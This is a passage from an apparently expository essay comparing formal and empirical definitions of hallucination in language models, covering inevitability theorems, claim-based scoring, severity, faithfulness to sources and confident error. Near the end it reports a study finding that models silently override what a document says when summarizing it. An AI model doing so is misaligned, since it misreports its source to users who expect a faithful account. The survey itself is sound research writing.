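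*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* contains a version of this argument for models that choose their outputs at random. Its truth map rejects only the model's most probable output, and the paper measures hallucination as the total probability that the model gives to rejected strings. That total can be tiny. If a model spreads its probability evenly over a million wordings, rejecting one makes the model wrong only once in a million tries. Rejecting enough of each state's most probable outputs to cover 99% of its probability fixes this. Finitely many strings are always enough, so F still accepts almost everything, but each state is now wrong at least 99% of the time on infinitely many prompts.

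### Answers that mean the same

An F that accepts "Lima, Peru" but rejects "Lima" is a strange model of truth. So we should also require F to be closed under paraphrase, so that if it accepts one answer to a prompt, it accepts every other string that would mean the same thing in reply to that prompt.

The obvious way to do this is to let F(sᵢ) contain every string that differs in meaning from all the outputs of the first i + 1 states. This requires sameness of meaning to be transitive, so that a chain of paraphrases can't lead from an accepted answer to a rejected one, though vague wording makes this doubtful. There must also be enough different meanings for every F(sᵢ) to contain a string, which is generally no problem, since "1", "2", "3" and so on all differ. For F to be computable, a program must be able to decide whether any two answers to a prompt mean the same thing.

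The last condition is hard to meet. If sameness of meaning included logical equivalence, no program could decide it, because first-order entailment is undecidable. A narrower notion, covering only differences such as spelling, synonyms and word order, might be decidable.

But the proof doesn't need a program that recognizes paraphrases. Instead of rejecting the outputs of many states at once, we can target one state per prompt, in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, so that every state is targeted infinitely often. On each prompt, F accepts every string that differs in meaning from the targeted state's output. Computing a training example then requires only a program that turns any answer into one with a different meaning, perhaps by swapping "yes" and "no" or putting "It is false that" in front of a sentence. This version also covers yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the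 outputs of several states could leave no answer to accept.

Prompts have paraphrases too, and "What is Peru's capital?" should have the same acceptable answers as "Capital of Peru?" We can ensure this by targeting states only on prompts that don't paraphrase an earlier one, and giving each paraphrase the same set of answers as the first version. This requires a program that recognizes when two prompts are paraphrases. If such a program exists and there are infinitely many different questions, every state still errs on infinitely many prompts.

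So Bowen Xu's objection is a good reason to reject the definition but not a good reason to reject the theorem.

### Responses that are never wrong

The constructions above all depend on our being free to choose a truth map that rejects the model's output. Suppose we admit only truth maps that accept "I don't know" for every prompt. A model that always outputs "I don't know" then never hallucinates, even without training, so the theorem is false for these maps. If a state in the earlier table had answered "I don't know" to "Capital of Peru?", none of these maps could have rejected it.

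Ziwei Xu and colleagues reply that their result concerns "useful" models, which may decline any number of questions but must eventually answer one from outside their training data. The diagonal construction can make any such answer wrong in some formal world.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes the theorem. A model that answers only one unseen prompt is guaranteed only one error, so "infinitely many errors" now requires infinitely many answers. The reply also assumes that every answer to an unseen prompt is wrong in some admissible world. That is true if the worlds are arbitrary, but not if they obey laws. Bowen Xu, who agrees that constant abstention is no solution, gives the example of a system that has learned 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x. We would expect it to work out 1 × 2 rather than answer "I don't know". If all admissible worlds obey arithmetic, "2" is as safe an answer as "I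 don't know", even though the prompt is new. A model could be useful without ever hallucinating by answering whenever the answer follows from facts it has learned and abstaining otherwise.

Computability partly determines how useful such a model can be. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura considers systems that answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" and never give a wrong definite answer. He shows that for some pairs of sets of questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no", no such computable system can give a definite answer to every question in both. One such pair is the statements that can be proved in a formal theory of arithmetic and those that can be refuted in it.

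A program similar to the one in the halting proof shows how this can happen. Ask a model, "Does this program output 'no' when given its own text?" Write a program D that puts this question to the model about whatever program it receives, outputs "yes" if the model answers "yes", and outputs "no" if the model answers "no" or abstains. Now give D its own text:

- If the model answers "yes", D outputs "yes", so the model is wrong.
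- If the model answers "no", D outputs "no", so the model is wrong.
- If the model abstains, D outputs "no", so the right answer was "yes".

A model that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain, even though anyone could settle the question by running D and waiting. The model can't run every program it is asked about, because some never halt and it has to respond to every prompt. Allowing abstention means that the model can avoid the error but must leave some questions unanswered. This is much better for most users, but the result, like the original theorem, doesn't indicate how often they would encounter such questions.

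Some benchmarks already distinguish hallucinations from other errors. *HalluScore* (2026) counts "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination, and treats a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty the same way. A model that always abstained would therefore have a hallucination rate of zero but get every question wrong, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of questions answered correctly.

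### From strings to claims

A set of acceptable strings still gives only two verdicts, and a long answer is usually partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a single sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method splits an answer y into a list A of short claims and checks each against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The answer's score is

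score(y) = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / (number of claims in A).

A model's score is the average over the prompts it doesn't decline. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

In tests on biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. These are old systems, but the figures show how much a score depends on how abstentions are counted. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and counting those as zeros would have lowered its score to 50.0%.

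Judging outputs by their claims also affects the impossibility result. Suppose a model hallucinates exactly when its output contains a false claim. Then a model can learn one true claim from its first training example and repeat it forever. Asked for the capital of Peru, it outputs "A shark is a fish." Since a claim has the same truth value whatever the prompt, this model never hallucinates in any world that fits the example. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating by stating any irrelevant truth, not only by saying "I don't know." To restore the theorem, we have to require that answers address the question and that earlier examples don't determine whether new answers are true. Min and colleagues do part of this by having annotators label irrelevant claims, which lower the score. But their score measures only how much of an answer is right, not how much it leaves out, so a model can raise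 its score by saying less.

Here is an invented answer to the prompt "Tell me about the death cap mushroom":

1. It grows near oaks. (True)
2. It has white gills. (True)
3. It is native to Europe. (True)
4. Cooking makes it safe to eat. (False)

The answer scores 0 on exact match with a reference text, and almost certainly would even if all four claims were true. It scores 75% on share of true claims. Judged by severity, it is about as bad as an answer can be, since someone who believed it could die. If the answer had been right about cooking but had wrongly placed the mushroom's origin in Australia, the first two scores would be the same, but the error would be minor.

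Adding true claims makes the problem worse. With sixteen more, the deadly answer would score 95%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on 6,733 queries. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each query, then made two altered versions, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For example, a model asked how many planets the solar system has might list them all correctly but give the total as nine.

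For questions with a single answer, they found:

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

The paragraphs contained about 22 claims each, so falsifying one made little difference to the overall share. Removing the answer made no difference, because an omission adds no false claim. Looking only at vital claims helps a lot in detecting falsehoods, though the last measure also flags 45% of the unaltered answers, some of which may contain real errors. Wanner and colleagues had less success with open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is unclear which facts are vital.

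### Severity and misleading truths

Reiter, who gave the earlier example of the vomiting patient, argues that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them do damage. He notes that researchers who evaluate medical summaries already separate critical errors from non-critical ones, and that a standard scheme for machine translation grades errors as major, minor or neutral. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) combines grading with claim extraction. A language model lists the claims in an AI-written research paper and labels each one that contradicts the original paper as major, such as a fabricated result, or minor, such as an overly strong generalization.

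He also cites *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of short hotel descriptions. The study examined 60 passages that paid annotators had marked as errors. Thirty-two contained no error, 13 were unlikely to draw a complaint, 13 might draw one, and only 2 were likely to seriously damage the company's reputation or lead to a demand for compensation. A simple count of marked errors would have given all 60 the same weight.

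Models with the same error rate can also differ in how severe their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models and graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity reduced the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral.

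These estimates are fragile. The ranking of the models changed greatly when Wang used a coarser scale, and the language models that did most of the grading agreed only moderately. The scale also mixes harm with invention. Its top grades are for confident invention, so a harmless invented detail could score higher than the dangerous false claim about cooking death caps, which need not be invented.

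The inevitability theorem doesn't show how serious the errors are. Whoever constructs the ground truth decides which answers are wrong, but nothing in the construction makes those errors important. All the errors it forces could be as minor as the one about the mushroom's origin.

Some misleading answers contain no false claim. Reiter gives an example from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". A reader would assume that Thomas also played for the Grizzlies, but he scored his 15 points for the other team. Reiter thinks any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

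Scoring by claims misses this error because each sentence is true by itself and readers form the false belief by combining them. A grader could add "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" to the list of claims, but would first have to judge what readers will infer. An acceptable-answer map avoids this problem in principle, since it applies to whole outputs and can reject the two sentences together while accepting each alone. But someone still has to decide which outputs mislead, and Schmidtová and colleagues found such judgments hard to obtain. They asked annotators to mark three error types, including "misleading", and only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks.

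## Faithfulness to a source document

The ground-truth function gives no special status to a document in the prompt. But in the tasks where researchers first studied hallucination in generated text, an output was good if it matched the source document, whether or not the document was true.

### From translation to summarization

Translation is the clearest case, because a correct translation of a false sentence is itself false. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) reserved the word "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which excluded ordinary mistranslations. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also treat hallucinations as extreme translation faults. They describe two prominent kinds: detached output, which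 has nothing to do with the source sentence, and oscillatory output, which repeats itself. They show that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce both. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) separates these two kinds from hallucinations that researchers provoke by changing the source slightly, for instance by misspelling a word.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if even one phrase lacked support in the source article. Their annotators checked single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.

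Maynez and colleagues sorted the unsupported parts of summaries by where the material came from. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". They call this an intrinsic hallucination because it recombines terms from the article in a way that misrepresents it. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic hallucination because the name appears nowhere in the article.

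The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* uses the same two terms but defines them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be checked against it. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, a claim that China has started clinical trials is extrinsic. The two definitions can classify the same phrase differently. The article on Goldsmith doesn't confirm or rule out that Khan had ever been mayor, so the phrase is intrinsic by the earlier definition and extrinsic by the survey's. The survey's definition has become standard, and the rest of this section uses it.

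An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One system's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year. The journalist's own summary also included it. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they improve the summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were erroneous. The grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter. It tells the grader to label a sentence unfaithful if it introduces anything absent from the source, or if the grader is in doubt. By this standard, adding "2016" is unfaithful even though the date is factually correct.

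### Entailment in both directions

The comparison with the source becomes more precise in the scheme of van Deemter, which checks for logical consequence in both directions. His example is a system that turns database entries into sentences. The entry describes some x as a restaurant with Italian food and low prices. Assuming that neither "Italian" and "Norwegian" nor "vegetarian" and "steak" can describe the same restaurant, the possible outputs fall into these categories:

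| Category | Output follows from input? | Input follows from output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: well matched | Yes | Yes | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| 1a: too weak | Yes | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| 1b: too weak, tautologous | Yes | No | "x is Italian or not" |
| 2a: too strong | No | Yes | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
| 2b: too strong, self-contradictory | No | Yes | "x is a veggie steak restaurant" |
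| 3a: independent | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| 3b: contradicts the input | No | No | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

In category 1, the output omits something from the input. In category 2, it keeps everything in the input and adds something, and in category 3 it both omits and adds. The odd cases, 1b and 2b, arise because, in classical logic, a tautology follows from everything and everything follows from a contradiction.

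Van Deemter built the scheme because older ones grouped together faults that carry different risks. The survey's "extrinsic" category covers both 2a and 3a, and the survey has no category for omissions. Dušek and Kasner's analysis records only whether entailment holds in each direction, so it cannot distinguish 3a from 3b.

A single truth function merges far more categories. Suppose f returns "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" for this entry. Then everything in categories 1a to 3b is a mismatch, and so is every other wording in category 0, such as "x serves cheap Italian food". Definition 4 also treats all mismatches as equally wrong. An output that says only that the restaurant is Italian leaves out something useful, but it counts the same as 2a, which could lead a vegetarian to a restaurant where they may find nothing to eat. An acceptable-answer map can accept all of category 0, but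 it still doesn't distinguish between the outputs it rejects.

Whether a category counts as an error also depends on the task. If the system has to express the whole entry, 1a is an error. If it has to summarize the entry, 1a may be what the user wants, because a summary must follow from its source but should leave some of it out. Van Deemter therefore thinks the full scheme applies only when the task is to express all the information in the input.

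The scheme doesn't depend on the real world. If the database is wrong and x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant, the last output in the table is true but still belongs in 3b. The scheme also ignores topic, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into 3a with "x is a veggie restaurant". In a pilot study on advertisements, van Deemter found additions that didn't follow from the input but were very probable given it, and it was unclear whether to call them hallucinations.

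### Choosing the reference world

Faithfulness and factuality differ in what they treat as settling truth, so one could try to cover both with a definition that leaves this open. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, do this with four components:

- A reference world W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible histories (such as instructions, dialogue and logs), and R is a set of rules for which states can go with which histories. In practice W may be a document, a database, a simulator or the facts about the real world.
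- A view function V, which selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x and that the model is supposed to have access to.
- A conflict policy P, which determines what prevails when sources disagree, such as "the document overrides outside knowledge".
- A truth function T, which assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to any claim c, given W, P and x.

An output y hallucinates with respect to W and P if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y. This condition depends on W and P but not on V, which helps to explain why a model erred. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model's view of W is empty, but the claim is still false because Jon Fosse won.

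Their opening example shows why the choice of W matters. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. Here is how the verdict changes with the reference world:

| | Passage as W | Real world as W |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict policy | Passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
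| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown | True |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Does the output hallucinate? | Yes | No |

The prompt and output are the same in both columns, so no single ground-truth function can give both verdicts. Someone has to decide first which function the task requires.

Liu and colleagues describe a fixed ground truth as the special case in which W never changes and the truth function only checks whether an answer belongs to a set. The ground-truth function f fits this description, with the formal world as W and f(s) as the only member of the set. Liu and colleagues argue that many tasks need more than a fixed ground truth. For example, an agent in a game may be able to see an object only if it picked up a lamp earlier.

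The lamp example is weaker than it looks. If the prompt includes the agent's history, then histories with and without the lamp are different strings, and f can give them different values. A function of the prompt fails only when the same prompt calls for different answers, either because the prompt omits something relevant or, as with Holmes, because people apply different standards to it. Once we fix W and P, the definition again gives us an acceptable-answer map, which accepts every output without a false claim. Liu and colleagues add an account of where the map comes from and a demand that people who measure hallucination state it.

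### Objections to the unified definition

Liu and colleagues say that their definition subsumes earlier ones, but it doesn't count an unknown claim as a hallucination. In another of their examples, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital, and the model gives it a capital and a population of two million. The claim about the capital is false, and the claim about the population is unknown. If the model had invented only the population, its output would not have counted as a hallucination, although an invented detail like this is a standard extrinsic hallucination and *Averaging Bias* would label it unfaithful.

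*Faithful by Design* (2026) had annotators grade summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of clinical trial records. They scored six aspects of faithfulness from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest mean score, 1.55, while the handling of statistics had a mean of 2.73. The sample had only 51 annotated pairs, but the most common fault in it was adding unsupported claims, which the unified definition does not count as hallucination unless they are also false.

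Treating the source as complete would close the gap, because anything it leaves out would count as false. Liu and colleagues do describe the article in their summarization example as a "complete and authoritative" account of the events. But under this rule, the correct year of the London election would also count as false.

Liu and colleagues discuss three other views of hallucination. One is that hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration, because models answer when they are unsure instead of abstaining. They reply with the example of a web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would report that it was unsure how to proceed, and the form would still not get submitted. But by their own definition, this agent has not hallucinated, because it has made no false claim. The example shows that calibration doesn't guarantee competence, but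 leaves open whether it would be enough to prevent hallucination.

On the second view, retrieval or better memory would solve the problem. The reply is that retrieval changes V, which helps when the truth consists of facts that can be looked up. But retrieval doesn't stop a model from misreading what it retrieves, and it is little use for questions that require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. This reply is stronger, since models produce unfaithful summaries even when the whole document is in the input.

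Liu and colleagues disagree with the third view, that a shared definition is pointless because summarization, question answering and web agents need different engineering. They respond that a shared definition would explain why a model might get better at faithful summaries and worse at factual accuracy, as the two tests use different reference worlds. The Holmes case supports them, because training a model to answer "221B Baker Street" would improve its score on one test and could lower it on the other.

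They also concede that open-ended questions have no complete W and that the choice of P may be subjective when sources disagree. The definition therefore makes the choice of standard explicit but no easier. An evaluator can pick a snapshot of Wikipedia, for example, but is then measuring agreement with that snapshot rather than truth.

### A program that only quotes

The inevitability theorem depends on choosing the ground truth after seeing the model's outputs. Suppose instead that the prompt s contains a source document D, and that an output y is acceptable exactly when D entails it, so F(s) = {y : D ⊨ y}, where ⊨ means "entails". Both D and the entailment relation are fixed before any model runs. If D contains the sentence "Lima is the capital of Peru" and the model outputs that sentence, no later choice can make the output unfaithful.

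A program that is always faithful is therefore easy to write. It outputs the first whole sentence in D that makes a statement. A document entails every statement in it, so the output is in F(s) for every source that contains a statement. The program is computable, needs no training, and never errs on these prompts, so the theorem is false for this kind of truth map. Like the model that always answers "I don't know", the quoting program avoids error by doing very little, but its user learns something from the document.

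The argument assumes that a sentence means the same alone as it did in the document. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested how often this fails. They collected 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences from news articles, and asked people to look for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
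| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% |
| A connection between passages is false | 1.1% |
| A connecting word has lost what it connected to | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| At least one of these | 30.3% |

Given the source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", the summary "He eats an apple" is faithful only if "he" refers to John. Another article reported that an Indian army team planned to clean up Mount Everest because climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash there. One summary left out the trash and said "That's why" the team was going right after saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit, which made those failures appear to be the reason for the trip.

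Zhang and colleagues count only the first and third problems as failures of entailment, and these affected at most 5% of the summaries. Both arise when a system puts separate passages next to each other, so a program that quotes one whole sentence avoids them. But that program can still mislead readers. If a document begins "Everyone knew the bank was safe. Everyone was wrong", quoting only the first sentence gives readers the opposite of what the writer meant. The safest program copies the entire document, which puts it in van Deemter's category 0 and takes nothing out of context. This program is a very poor summarizer, but it avoids these errors, and the theorem is about whether errors are avoidable.

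A different problem arises when a source contradicts itself, for example by dating the opening of a shop to 1990 on one page and to 1992 on another. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every output is faithful to this document, including "The shop is on the Moon". The negation of every output follows too, so every output also contradicts the document. Van Deemter sets such inputs aside and points to paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. A conflict policy could also resolve the contradiction, for example by letting the later page override the earlier one, but then a program that quoted the earlier page would be unfaithful. The program can avoid this by attributing the quotation, as in "According to page 1, the shop opened in 1990", which is true of the document whichever date is right.

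### Answering every question the source settles

If someone asks whether a contract allows subletting, replying with the contract's first sentence is not enough, so we need a stricter requirement. The prompt now consists of a source D and a yes-or-no question about a statement q. The model must answer "yes" if D entails q, "no" if D entails the negation of q, and "not settled" otherwise.

Whether a program can do this depends on how much the source can express. For van Deemter's restaurant entries, the program looks up the relevant field. If the source and the question are built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", the program can try every combination of true and false, which always works, though n simple statements have 2ⁿ combinations. If the source can also use "for all" and "there exists" with relations between things, as in first-order logic, no program can do it in every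 case.

A source might describe a simple machine by giving its starting position and one rule for each kind of step, and the question might be whether the machine ever stops. If the machine stops, even after a million steps, the source entails that it does, because applying the rules that many times proves it. If the machine never stops, the source doesn't entail that it stops. A model that answered "yes" exactly when the source entails that the machine stops would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

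The obstruction remains even if we relax the requirement to allow any reply when the source leaves the question open. This relaxation fits the definition of Liu and colleagues, which accepts unknown claims. If the source is a short list of axioms for arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" to everything provable from them and "no" to everything refutable from them, whatever it does with the rest. This follows from the result that Imamura used for systems that abstain.

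If a claim q follows from the source D in first-order logic, it has a finite proof. A program can search for proofs of q and of its negation at the same time, and if D settles the question, one of the searches will succeed. Otherwise, both run forever. A model has to respond to every prompt, so it must stop searching at some point, but no computable rule guarantees that it has searched long enough.

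As with the halting problem, there is a single truth map that no model can match on every question, so this obstruction fits ordinary language better than the diagonal construction does. But it doesn't force a model to be unfaithful, because a model that abstains whenever it hasn't found a proof never gives an unsupported answer, though it leaves some questions that the document settles unanswered. Most questions about contracts and medical records need only a lookup or a few steps of inference, so the hard cases would rarely come up.

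### Models with documents

Ziwei Xu and colleagues exempt models with external knowledge from Theorem 3, because these models learn about f from more than training examples. They state the theorem's practical implication for models "trained only with input-output pairs", and call external knowledge a potentially effective remedy in the formal world. They leave open whether it scales to real tasks and whether models can find the right sources.

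The exemption depends on the assumption that the knowledge base is right about f. Adding text to the prompt isn't enough, because the theorem covers every prompt, including one that contains an encyclopedia, and an arbitrary f can contradict the encyclopedia on every page. For faithfulness to a source document, the assumption is true by definition, since the document is the standard.

So the theorem gives no reason to expect unfaithful answers from models that have the relevant document, yet they occur. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models working from supplied sources, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. A program with no intelligence could beat all 12 by copying the source. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the exact rates depend on the automated judge that scored them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness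 in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that purpose-built detectors and language models used as judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations.

More recent work finds the same faults. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that models' summaries often contain subtle distortions, such as changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers Bodanki and colleagues' study of a generative tool built into electronic health records. The tool regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patient records. Ignoring records is an omission, so a count of hallucinations would miss it.

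Some unfaithful answers may come from a conflict between standards, as in the Holmes case. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, meant to make models helpful and honest, causes them to silently override what a document claims. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were asked to summarize documents in one sentence. One version of the prompt also told them to report only what the document stated, without judging whether it was true. This instruction states what Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy. Without it, a model that corrects a document's false claim in a summary is unfaithful to the document, but a reader who wants the truth might welcome the correction.

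## Fabrication, honest mistakes and failed computation

Comparing an output with a source document or with f shows whether the output is wrong, but not what went wrong. For that we need to know what evidence the model had and how it arrived at its answer. Here are five invented cases, in all of which the model states its answer flatly:

| Case | Request | Output | Truth | How the model got there |
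|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Name a book on Lisbon's trams | An author, title and page number | No such book exists | It combined typical names and titles |
| Repeated falsehood | Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | Yes | No | Many training documents say so |
| Wrong inference | Where was Tom Hale born? | Leeds | Whitby, on a family holiday | His parents lived in Leeds and his sisters were born there |
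| Failed calculation | Multiply these two 50-digit numbers | A number with some wrong digits | A different number | It stopped before finishing the working |
| Lucky guess | When is Tom Hale's birthday? | 14 March | 14 March | It had no information and picked a date |

The first four outputs differ from f(s), and the formal definition doesn't distinguish between them. The fifth equals f(s), so it passes, although the model had no more basis for the date than for the book.

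The repeated falsehood can't even arise in the setting of Ziwei Xu and colleagues, where the training examples contain no errors.

Acceptable-answer maps and claim-based scores also accept a lucky guess, because they depend only on the prompt and the output. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It has strong support if it comes from a calibrated test with logs that could expose an error, and weak support if a language model produces it because such numbers are typical of lab reports. The sentence and its truth value are the same in both cases, so a definition of fabrication has to depend on something besides the prompt, the output and the truth.

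### Support in the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge outputs against the evidence available to the model. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. They treat factuality as a separate problem because judging it requires an authoritative source outside the model.

They give examples to show that hallucinating is different from being wrong. Suppose the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and asks where the document says they took place. "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model can also be wrong without hallucinating if its training data was wrong or has gone out of date. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't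 exist.

By this definition, the invented citation is a hallucination and the answer about the Great Wall is not, because Bang and colleagues exclude anything that some part of the training data supports. The lucky guess should count as a hallucination even though it is true, since nothing in the training data supports the date. The wrong inference is harder to classify because the training data neither states nor contradicts "Leeds", and "inconsistent" could mean "contradicted" or "unsupported".

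The excuse covers many errors, since a large enough collection of web pages will contain support for almost any popular falsehood. But it correctly separates errors learned from the training data, which call for better data, from inventions like the bookstore, where the model needs to recognize that it has no data.

The definition is hard to apply because few people outside a model's developer can search the model's training data, so HalluLens uses substitutes. Two of its three extrinsic tasks check answers against Wikipedia, on the assumption that the model trained on it, and the third tests whether the model declines to answer questions about things that don't exist. A lucky guess would pass the Wikipedia tasks, so the benchmark is less strict than the definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction between hallucination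 and factuality and the same three tasks.

Whether hallucination in this sense is inevitable depends on what "inconsistent" means. If it means "contradicted by the training data", the inevitability theorem is false, because a program can avoid contradiction by storing its training examples, repeating the stored answer to any prompt it has seen, and outputting anything for the rest. If it means "unsupported by the training data", then in an arbitrary formal world every definite answer to an unseen prompt is a hallucination, even a correct one, because the examples carry no information about other prompts. Proving this requires no diagonal construction, but a model can avoid these hallucinations by declining to answer.

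### False memorization and false generalization

Bowen Xu classifies errors by how they arise and does not count every error as a hallucination. He excludes outdated knowledge, for example. His Type I hallucination is false memorization, in which the output contradicts facts in the training data. He compares it to the common false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Type II is false generalization, in which the evidence permits several generalizations and the learner adopts one that turns out to be wrong, such as the theory that the Earth is the center of the universe.

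Xu thinks that developers can in principle correct every Type I error, because a training set is finite, but that the problem of induction makes Type II errors inevitable. Training a second model to detect Type II errors doesn't solve this, because the detector has to generalize too.

The errors that the diagonal construction forces all fall on prompts outside the state's training examples, so none of them are Type I. But Type II includes both the inference that Hale was born in Leeds, which a careful biographer might have made, and presumably the invented book, which nobody would infer from anything. Showing that Type II errors are inevitable therefore doesn't show that inventing books is inevitable.

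A lucky guess doesn't count as a Type II hallucination, because that type requires the generalization to be false. Xu illustrates this by drawing the same output twice, once as a hallucination and once as a fact, and notes that the learner can't tell during training which it will be.

He also thinks that hard or unsolvable problems don't have to cause hallucination, since a model can answer "I am not able to solve that". This seems right for the failed calculation. A program that multiplies step by step can count its steps and report that it stopped early. But a language model that produces the digits directly has no such count, and may give no sign that anything went wrong.

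### Confident errors

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define hallucination as confident error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. They limit their argument mainly to short factual questions with clear answers.

Their case for the definition starts from the drawback of avoiding errors by abstaining. A model can withhold its least confident answers, but this works well only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail to separate them. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, its scores don't help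 anyone find the errors.

Yona and colleagues calculate what it would cost to cut errors from 25% of all questions to 5%:

| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Under 5% |

In the first row, a model asked 1,000 questions would go from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones to 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 refusals. About one in eight of its remaining answers would be wrong. The row comes from a simulation with 25,000 synthetic answers, so the exact percentages depend on how Yona and colleagues distributed the confidence scores. They report that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, though some come from models as old as GPT-4.

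Their alternative is to keep the uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain. They measure how well a model does this by comparing two quantities for each assertion A. One is the model's confidence, conf(A), which is the share of repeated answers to the same question that don't contradict A. The other is decisiveness, dec(A), which is the probability a reader would give A on the basis of the wording alone. Then

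faithfulness = 1 − (the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over all assertions in the response).

This is faithfulness to the model's own state, not to a source document. Suppose that a model, asked for Hale's birthday ten times, answers "14 March" twice and gives other dates the rest of the time. Its confidence in 14 March is 0.2. If it answers "14 March" without a caveat and a reader would give that answer a probability of 0.95, the response scores 0.25. If the model had added that it was guessing, and the reader's probability had dropped to 0.2, the response would have scored 1. So this measure gives a low score to a lucky guess stated without a caveat, which doesn't count as a confident error because the answer is correct.

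Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure averaged over confidence levels. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5.

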